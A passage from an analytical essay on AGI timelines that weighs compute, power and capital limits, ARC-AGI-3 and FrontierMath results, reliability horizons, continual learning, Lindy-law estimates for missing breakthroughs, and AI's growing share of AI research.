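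Data centers have grown quickly towards that size. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest site in November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI lists it at 1.1 million H100-equivalents and expects no larger site until October 2027. Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site by January 2028. If the site opens on time and Meta uses all of them for 300 days, at 8-bit precision and 40% of peak speed, it could complete a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is within a factor of three of Epoch AI's figure for 2030.

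Connecting a data center to the grid can take longer than building it. A company needs a site with permits and a large connection already in place, and other electricity users may object. When Amazon tried to draw 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal avoided shared grid costs. Developers can avoid local limits by generating power on site or spreading a training run over several regions. With three to five years' notice, they could also pay for new gas or solar plants. Epoch AI expected the power infrastructure for a 2030 training run to cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a developer that can afford the chips can probably afford the power too, but it has to start early.

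### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. After their first-quarter results, they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, mostly on AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows these plans rising from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then standing at $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft made the only cut, of $5 billion, because suppliers delivered capacity late.

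Spending can't keep growing by 77% a year. It would rise from $725 billion in 2026 to about $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.3 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029, roughly 12% of the present US economy. The forecasts for 2027 already imply slower growth. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely, an increase of just under 40%. Bank of America expects up to $1.16 trillion, according to the Italian news report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026).

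The companies have also used up the cash that paid for the early growth. In the first nine months of 2026, these four and Oracle invested $556.9 billion, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses generated. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports that this was the first time since 2011 their investment had exceeded their cash flow. They now depend more on lenders and shareholders, who have become nervous. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes part of a sharp fall in technology shares in October to fears about the spending.

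AI revenue is much smaller than this investment but is growing faster. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Together, these are about a tenth of what the four companies planned to invest in 2026. But data centers last for years, so their cost can be spread over that time. Google says about 65% of its technical investment goes on servers and networking equipment, which last six years, and the rest on buildings, which last between seven and 40. If all four companies have the same mix and the buildings last 20 years, the 2026 purchases cost about $90 billion a year. Adding the 2025 purchases and a trillion dollars of purchases in 2027 brings the total to about $270 billion a year, before electricity, staff and interest. Ordinary cloud customers and advertising will cover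 some of that, but AI revenue still has to grow several times over to cover the rest.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and outside investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for it. Broadcom agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. But Broadcom also profits from the AI boom, so if demand for AI collapsed, it would have to cover the losses just as its own sales were falling. Epoch AI was also writing in August, before share prices fell in October.

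The Information, by contrast, argues that capital is already the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that each gigawatt of capacity costs up to $50 billion. At that price, the six gigawatts needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $300 billion, more than any of the four companies planned to invest in 2026. A company could use the site for other work before and after the run, so it wouldn't have to recover the whole cost from one model. For now, chips and sites seem to be the tighter limit, since Microsoft had money it couldn't spend on time. Money is more likely to become the limit around 2028, when continued growth would cost trillions of dollars a year.

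### What slower growth would do to forecasts

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's time horizons. In their model, compute helps in two ways. Developers use some of it to train larger models and some to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Both research compute and time horizons grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive

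$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = c\,\frac{d\log K}{dt}$$

where $Y$ is the time horizon, $K$ is total research compute and $c$ is a constant. If growth in compute falls from fourfold to twofold a year, its logarithm grows half as fast, so a horizon that had been doubling every seven months takes 14. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a month of full-time work would then take about four years instead of two.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. They forecast that AI will succeed half the time on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. This delay is longer because models reach 80% later, so more of the remaining progress has to happen at the slower rate.

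Whitfill and colleagues tested the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods at different scales. Horizons rose with compute roughly as the theory predicts, though they levelled off somewhat at the top, and the researchers don't consider the result decisive. The record since 2024 fits less well. METR's doubling time for recent models is less than half its long-run figure, yet OpenAI's research compute grew at a fairly steady rate throughout. Something other than the amount of compute, perhaps the switch to reinforcement learning, must have sped up progress, and it could do so again during a slowdown.

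Toby Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027, which fits his argument that developers will soon exhaust the easy gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also expects compute growth to slow within a few years but sees no reason for a "wall". Even with flat spending, companies would add chips every year, the chips would improve, and researchers could keep training new models with the compute they had.

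### Better algorithms as an offset

Better algorithms could make up for some of the missing compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5 each year, while Genewein and colleagues use a factor of about three in their Google DeepMind report. Over four years, these rates compound to gains of about 150-fold and 81-fold. The cost of running a model falls faster, by a factor of five to ten each year, but part of that fall comes from cheaper chips. Reasoning methods brought a one-off tenfold saving in pretraining, and nobody knows how often gains of that size will occur.

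Much depends on whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if compute growth slowed. The table assumes that compute has been growing fourfold a year and algorithms have been improving 3.5-fold a year.

| Case | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Past trend | 4× a year | 3.5× a year | 14× a year |
| Compute slows, algorithms do not | 2× | 3.5× | 7× |
| Both slow | 2× | 1.9× | 3.7× |

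The last row follows the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which researchers need compute for experiments and come up with fewer useful ideas without it. The time horizon then takes twice as long to double. In the middle row, the doubling time lengthens only from seven months to about nine and a half.

The outcome in the middle row is more likely if good ideas are scarcer than the chips to test them, because AI systems that do research could then supply more ideas. If the chips for large experiments are scarcer, millions of AI researchers would have to wait for them. Whitfill and colleagues leave out the possibility of AI research labor driving rapid progress without more compute. If that happened, the delays they estimate would be too long.

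## Whether the gains carry over to new problems and real work

Supporters and critics of current AI methods both expect test scores to keep rising. Critics can accept those scores and still doubt that a model could solve a problem unlike any in its training, do a job without hidden mistakes, or get better at that job over a year. These abilities are harder to test than exam knowledge, and researchers have put the most work into testing whether models can solve new kinds of problems.

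### New puzzles

The best-known tests of how AI handles new problems are the ARC-AGI series, which began with François Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a hidden rule to work out. A simple one might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of the dot inside it. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, combines several rules in one puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people spend about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and about five minutes on one from the second.

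ARC-AGI-2 includes only puzzles that at least two members of the public solved, out of the two to ten who tried each one, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 solved 3% of them. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that models in two years would be "somewhat better than today, but only somewhat". Fourteen months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

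Some of that gain probably came from training on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it presented the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)", the correct colour. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained plenty of ARC material. A developer could also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not. A score of 90% therefore shows that models have mastered this type of puzzle, but it is weaker evidence about how they would handle an unfamiliar type.

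### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to work out by trial and error what the guards do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To make practising on the 25 public games less useful, the foundation made the other 110 different and keeps them private.

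The score depends on how few actions the player takes. If a typical successful human finishes a level in $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the AI scores

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a small bonus for beating the human. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. The following scores are for private games, under the same basic test conditions.

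| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people, usually out of about ten, beat each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that people finished 145 of their 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on those games. Astra scored higher, 62.7%, on the private games, which are harder.

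Astra also has a much more famous score of 99.9%, which it got with a different harness (the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's alternative keeps the reasoning and summarises old material instead of deleting it. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

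For Astra, a harness with the same two features raised the score on private games from 62.7% to 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with this harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did, because the two models used different harnesses.

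Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* suspect that the higher score reflects heavy optimisation of the setup. That objection would be serious if the harness contained hints about the games. The foundation found that one such harness, built by outside researchers, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in one public game but left it at 0% in another. OpenAI, however, used general settings that any customer can turn on. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such settings as fair, provided that testers report them and their cost. The 62.7% score is therefore better for comparing models from different companies, while 99.9% is closer to what Astra can do in normal use.

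Astra also learned the games quickly. With the second harness, it used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it won, but says this was wrong for the best models. However, the score counts only moves in the game, and leaves out the reasoning between moves, everything the model learned in training, and the financial cost. Astra's run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus a bonus for winning.

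Developers may also have trained for this type of game once its format was public. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Claude Opus 5 had improved much less on his games than on ARC-AGI-3. On one game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out after Opus 5.

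Greg Brockman suggested at Astra's launch that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation calls Astra a step change but doesn't claim that it is AGI. It notes that the games in ARC-AGI-3 are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite way to win. It also says it warned when it launched the test that a top score would not prove AGI. That position is reasonable, but it makes the ARC-AGI series a poor way to settle whether AGI has arrived, because the foundation defines its task as measuring whatever gap remains and builds a new test when models pass the old one.

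### Research mathematics

FrontierMath consists of original, unpublished problems with answers that software can check. Many would take a specialist hours or days. Todd reports that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. On Tier 4, the hardest group, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98%.

Every problem of this kind already has a known answer. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having a new insight, but by October AI had solved hundreds of open problems. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving one of them, the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that if no single closure would cut off part of a road network, you can choose a set of loops that together use every road exactly twice. Another result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, would settle one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, but mathematicians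 have not yet formally validated it.

Solving open mathematical problems is in one way better evidence that a model can handle new problems than solving the ARC games, since a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found. It is weaker evidence about other fields. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models do well where they have broad knowledge of a subject and a precise check can show whether their answers are right, and mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. The paper adds that human reasoning doesn't depend on subject knowledge in this way. That seems too strong, because a clever person who has never studied topology can't do research in it either.

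### Two famous studies of failure

Much of the case that language models only imitate reasoning rests on two papers from Apple. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems from a standard test. Most models did somewhat worse, although the method of solution was the same. The paper also tested problems with an irrelevant detail added. In one, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy on such problems fell by as much as 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview.

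The finding about changed numbers was less secure. Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of the declines could be due to chance, and that the new numbers were often larger, which makes the arithmetic harder. Adding irrelevant details was a better test, and it revealed a real weakness in 2024 models, although o1-preview's accuracy fell far less than that of the weakest models.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty they could increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. The models did well with a few disks, but beyond a certain number their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to reason less, even though they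 had room for more reasoning. Giving them the correct method hardly improved their results.

Alex Lawsen, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objected that 15 disks require 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write out. Some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. When he asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they wrote it correctly. For *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a Spanish team repeated the experiments. Models easily solved large river puzzles once the researchers removed the impossible ones, but they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. Eight disks take only 255 moves, so lack of space can't fully explain the failure.

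Knowing a method and carrying it out for hundreds of steps without a slip are different abilities. Small errors compound, as in LeCun's formula, unless something catches them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) used a small, cheap model to solve a 20-disk puzzle that takes over a million moves. The researchers asked for one move at a time and had several copies of the model vote on each. But they also supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the result shows that software can make a model's execution reliable, not that the model could have organised the job itself.

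Bakshi describes a similar dispute over whether language models understand what other people believe. GPT-4 matched or beat people on most of a standard set of tests, but other researchers found that models did much worse on questions reworded to be trickier. Researchers should therefore check that a score holds up on a changed version of the test before trusting it. But the failures were in models from 2023 to 2025, so they are poor evidence about systems that now solve open problems in mathematics.

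### Reliability

A model fails about half the time on tasks as long as its 50% time horizon, METR's measure, and few employers would accept that failure rate. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, slightly shorter than on the newer set, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes.

Suppose that failures strike at a constant rate, like punctures on a long drive. Toby Ord proposed this as a simple model in 2025. The chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is then $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the failure rate, and the ratio of the two horizons is

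$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln(1/0.8)}{\ln 2} \approx 0.32$$

If Claude Opus 4.5 failed at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes. The measured ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon was 0.09, so the model failed at short tasks much more often than it would at a constant rate.

One explanation is that the model fails some tasks whatever their length. If it failed outright at 16% of all tasks, and made fatal mistakes at a constant rate on the rest, the ratio would be 0.09. Other combinations would also fit, with the same practical implication. Dividing a long job into short ones and checking each reduces the mistakes that build up over time, but it doesn't help with a ten-minute task that the model can't do. The user may not know in advance which tasks those are.

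The gap could still be a delay rather than a permanent limit. An 80% horizon that is 0.09 times the 50% horizon trails it by about 3.4 doublings. If both horizons double every 89 days, models reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about ten months after models first reach 50%. At METR's slower, long-run rate, the delay is a little under two years. Todd reports that the best 80% horizon had reached three hours by April 2026.

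Some jobs need a success rate far above 80%. On the S-shaped curve that fits Claude Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons, its 99% horizon would be about seven seconds, more than 11 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. A few hundred tasks are too few to check this estimate, so it should not be taken literally. But it shows how a model can complete five-hour tasks about half the time and still be unfit to run a payroll without supervision.

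### Whole jobs

Results on tests built from paid work vary widely depending on how much of the job the test includes. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing, and supply the files needed. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human's without knowing which was which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2's work was rated as good as or better than the human's about 71% of the time.

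The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including architectural plans, animated videos and video games. The projects had taken the original freelancers 29 hours on average. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. The other agents submitted corrupted files, left out parts of the work or produced work that looked amateurish.

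The two results are compatible. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and ends in one document, while a freelance project may involve several kinds of files and specialised software, and one bad component can spoil the whole. The low score on freelance projects partly reflects their length and complexity, and partly their heavy reliance on visual design, at which the models of 2025 were weak. Both results describe models from before the large gains of 2026, so 2.5% is a baseline for measuring progress and not an estimate of what agents can do now.

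Companies also publish praise from customers. In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, a research manager at the legal AI company Harvey said the model approached legal work as a discerning lawyer would. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI chose the quotation and Harvey sells products built on such models. Neither the quotation nor a high GDPval score shows how often someone has to catch a serious mistake by the model.

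### Learning that lasts

A new employee who learns in March that a client hates phone calls still knows it in November. Language-model systems can imitate this kind of memory in several ways, but only some of them change the model itself.

The gains on ARC-AGI-3 came partly from better memory within a game. Astra kept notes in a shorthand it had made up, recording where objects were and which moves to make next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote software for the maze game, starting with a program to find a route and adding others for fighting guards and predicting patrols. This learning is useful, but none of it changed the model's parameters, so Astra would lose it if someone deleted the notes and programs. Learning kept in retained reasoning or summaries can be lost in the same way, and each new summary also drops some detail.

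A handful of examples can be enough to usefully update a model's parameters. In the 2024 ARC competition, test-time training, which briefly trains the model on each puzzle's examples before asking for an answer, reached 53.5% on the first version of the puzzles. The winners of the 2025 competition combined it with computer-generated practice puzzles and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters. But the parameter changes are specific to each puzzle, and the model doesn't build on what it learned from earlier ones.

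Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) came closer to lasting learning in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. Their model read a passage, wrote its own study notes and then trained on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. When the researchers repeated this with one passage after another, the model gradually forgot the earlier ones. This overwriting of old knowledge by new training is a long-standing problem, and it remains the main obstacle to a model that learns throughout a year of work.

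No score on ARC-AGI-3 could show that anyone has solved continual learning, because agents start each game afresh. A better test would give an agent the same job for several months, then compare it with a new copy that had access to all the same files. If the experienced agent did no better, everything it had learned would be in the files. That might be enough for many jobs, and supporters of current methods could fairly ask why it matters where the knowledge is kept.

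### Which doubts survive

The 2026 results refute the claim that these systems can't work out unfamiliar rules for themselves, at least in small worlds with a definite goal. They also refute the claim that language models can't contribute new results to mathematics. The older claim that pretraining alone would not be enough has held up better. In March 2026, the foundation reported that models without a reasoning step still did poorly on the first ARC puzzles, seven years after they appeared.

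The doubt about lasting learning largely remains, because the working systems rely on notes and the experimental ones forget. Doubts about reliability are weaker than they were, since models keep getting better at longer tasks, but nobody has shown that they reach the standard a hospital or a bank would need. It is less clear whether AI can handle a complete, loosely specified project, because the most informative results come from 2025 models.

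Evaluators can't tell how much of Astra's success came from general ability and how much from practice on similar games, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. Sarma and colleagues recommend private tests and fresh questions every month, and note that models often master leading benchmarks in less than two years. Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3 in six months. New questions of a familiar type would help against memorisation, but neither they nor any current test would show whether a model could invent a new field of research or run a company for a year. The ARC Prize Foundation is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation, for which no answer key can exist in advance.

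## How long a missing idea would take to find

Even if present methods fall short of AGI, the delay could be only a few years. If the field lacks an idea, the delay depends on how long researchers take to find it and how long companies take to put it to use. People who think something is missing disagree widely about how long that will be. Sarma and colleagues associate the view that targeted innovations will be enough with AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s, and the view that deep learning itself will hit fundamental limits with AGI in the 2050s or later.

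### Hassabis's missing breakthroughs

Demis Hassabis expects AGI sooner than either group, though he too thinks something is probably missing. He ran Google DeepMind until August 2026 and is now its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. In a January interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said that, if pushed, he would bet that AGI needs one or two more big breakthroughs. The gaps he listed were in continual learning, memory, long-term planning, and efficient use of the context window (the material a model can consider at one time). But he was sure that large models like today's would be a key component of AGI. He named much the same gaps in April, in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*.

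Hassabis's dates have changed much more than his list. In January he put AGI five to ten years away. By October he had cut that to two or three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), which attributes his growing confidence partly to progress with AI agents. He has also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

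The new date is striking because his definition of AGI is demanding. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as requiring every cognitive ability people have, including the ability to invent something like general relativity or a new genre of art. In January Hassabis said AI systems were "nowhere near" this. Marcus shares the definition and expects no AGI this decade. If Hassabis's October estimate is right, researchers have at most three years to find whatever is missing and build it into a working system.

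### Estimating the wait from the last one

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that such a short wait is quite possible. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he argues that even if language models can never become AGI, AGI need not be far away. He thinks AGI will almost certainly use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. Critics such as LeCun think the field went wrong after it adopted deep learning, when it turned to language models. On that view, AGI needs an advance about as large as the transformer, which dates from 2017.

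Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Suppose $s$ years have passed since the last advance of a given size. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between that advance and the next, the chance that the next one arrives within $t$ years is

$$P(T \le t) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

To see why, let $T$ be the remaining wait in years, so the whole gap lasts $s+T$ years. The wait is $t$ years or less exactly when at least $s/(s+t)$ of the gap has already passed. Since every fraction is equally likely, the chance of this is $1 - s/(s+t) = t/(s+t)$. The chance reaches 25% when $t$ is a third of $s$, and 50% when $t$ equals $s$.

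| Last comparable advance | Years before 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multilayer neural networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

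The dates are Alexander's, and his argument uses the two middle rows. He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs an advance as large as deep learning should expect a 25% chance of that advance within about five years, which is roughly when many supporters of present methods expect AGI. But the same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance as large as the transformer takes more than 27 years. His argument is therefore a good reason not to be sure that AGI is distant, but it gives little reason to be confident that AGI is close.

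Alexander's own list of advances allows a rough test of the formula. In 1976, nine years after the multilayer network, it would have given a 50% chance of another major advance by 1985, but the next one on his list came in 2010. In 2013, three years into modern deep learning, it would have given a 50% chance by 2016, and the transformer arrived a year later. Two cases are too few to validate the formula, but the first shows that the long waits it allows for do happen.

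The choice of row changes the 25% point from eight months to more than five years, and the formula can't determine which row applies. If models lack only a way to keep learning after release, and developers can add this to existing systems the way they added reasoning, the first row may be the closest match. Someone who shares Marcus's view that AGI will combine deep learning with something else might choose the third.

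### Finding the right idea, or several

An advance as important as the transformer might still not be the one AGI needs. For example, it could make models a thousand times cheaper to run without improving their memory. If the next big advance has a 50% chance of being the one AGI needs, the chance of having that one within three years falls from 25% to about 12%.

Needing several ideas lengthens the wait further. If $n$ independent searches run at the same time, and each follows Alexander's formula, the chance that all of them succeed within $t$ years is

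$$\left(\frac{t}{t+s}\right)^n$$

With $s = 9$, researchers have a 25% chance of finding a single missing idea within three years. Reaching a 25% chance of finding every missing idea takes nine years if there are two, about 15 years if there are three and about 145 years if there are 23, the number of separate requirements Bakshi counts. The wait is longer if researchers can't start looking for the second idea until they have the first.

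Treating the searches for missing ideas as independent is probably too pessimistic. A method that lets a model keep learning would also improve its memory, so Hassabis's list may contain fewer separate problems than entries. More researchers or better tools would also speed up every search at once. Still, whether one idea is missing or three changes the forecast date for AGI more than most benchmark evidence does.

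The field may not need a single large breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues attribute the steady fall in the compute needed for a given result largely to many small improvements, with a few breakthroughs like the transformer playing a smaller part. If continual learning arrives in the same way, nobody will be able to date the missing idea, even afterwards, and counting years since 2017 is the wrong way to estimate the wait. However, this evidence is about getting the same results with less compute, and gaining a new ability may be different.

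### Putting the idea to use

ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. If someone invents a better method in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could immediately give it enormous computing power. An idea found in 2029 would lead to a mature system in 2034 if it took as long to develop as the transformer did, but in 2030 if it took only a year.

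The shorter lag is plausible for an addition to language models. A company could add a continual-learning method to its existing model and test it with its existing customers. A replacement for language models would take longer if it needed data that hardly exists yet, such as the first-person video that builders of world models want. Companies would also have to recognise the right idea, which may look unimpressive until someone has spent a lot of money on it.

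If scaling stops working, Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while companies try out proposals they already have, after which progress resumes from where it left off. He thinks they won't risk new paradigms while language models keep improving, although Hassabis told Kantrowitz that DeepMind was pursuing both at full force. An early start makes a short delay more likely. But his estimate depends on one of the existing proposals working and on companies still having the money to test them. More money would be hard to raise from nervous investors just after scaling had visibly failed.

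### More researchers, harder problems

Each new idea may be harder to find than the last, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Alexander answers that fields also attract more researchers over time, and that the two effects usually cancel out, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. Because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, he expects the next advance sooner than the formula implies.

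The size of this effect depends on how fast research effort grows and how much work the next idea takes, and nobody knows either well. If effort has grown by 20% a year since 2017 and continues to do so, researchers would repeat the previous nine years' work in just over three. Applying Lindy's law to the work done instead of the years passed would then reduce the 50% point from nine years to about three. But if the next idea takes five times as much work as this assumes, the 50% point returns to about nine years.

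The growth of the whole field also overstates how much the search for new methods has grown. Most researchers at the leading companies are improving current models, and the best-known start-ups pursuing alternatives have raised only a few billion dollars between them. If current methods stalled, many more people would switch to looking for alternatives, but they would be starting late.

### Whether AI is speeding up the search

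AI could shorten the wait by doing some of the research. In Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of DeepMind, attributes the company's faster model development to AI that helps build later AI, but he does not say how much faster it has become. Most of the evidence on this question comes from AI companies, which hold the useful data and, as Sarma and colleagues note, have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution.

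Anthropic has published the most specific figures. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

These two findings are consistent. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. At that speed, Alexander's three-year wait for a 25% chance would shrink to a little over two years. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half the total time. Sarma and colleagues suggest a similar threshold. They think forecasters should revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

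At Anthropic, Claude writes code faster than people can check it, so human review now limits how fast the work goes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If the problems are getting harder, automation might be necessary just to keep progress at its present rate. Sarma and colleagues make this point when they warn that increasing the inputs to research faster need not speed up its results.

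Researchers are unreliable judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had roughly quadrupled their output, according to gentic.news. But in a randomised trial that METR ran with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI help while believing that it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is little evidence of how much they help today, but it does show that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all.

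OpenAI made a broader claim in *Research acceleration* in September 2026. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose the priorities. The system needed human intervention in more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts that an intelligence explosion has begun, thinks OpenAI's results on real research tasks are flat.

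Outside researchers have tested something closer to the search for a new idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers checked one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. These results suggest that running a study and producing a sound one take different abilities, though two cases are very few and stronger models have appeared since.

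Anthropic has measured one part of research judgement by comparing a model's choice of the next step in recorded research sessions with the human's. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. This is progress on what people often call taste. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing a project that will still look worthwhile in two years, and Anthropic still counted choosing problems as a human advantage.

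If these abilities keep improving, the search could get much faster. In September 2026, 22 researchers wrote that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will be automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. But Genewein and colleagues point out that obstacles usually slow self-improvement loops eventually, and that nobody knows when that would happen here.

### Whether present systems could invent their successors

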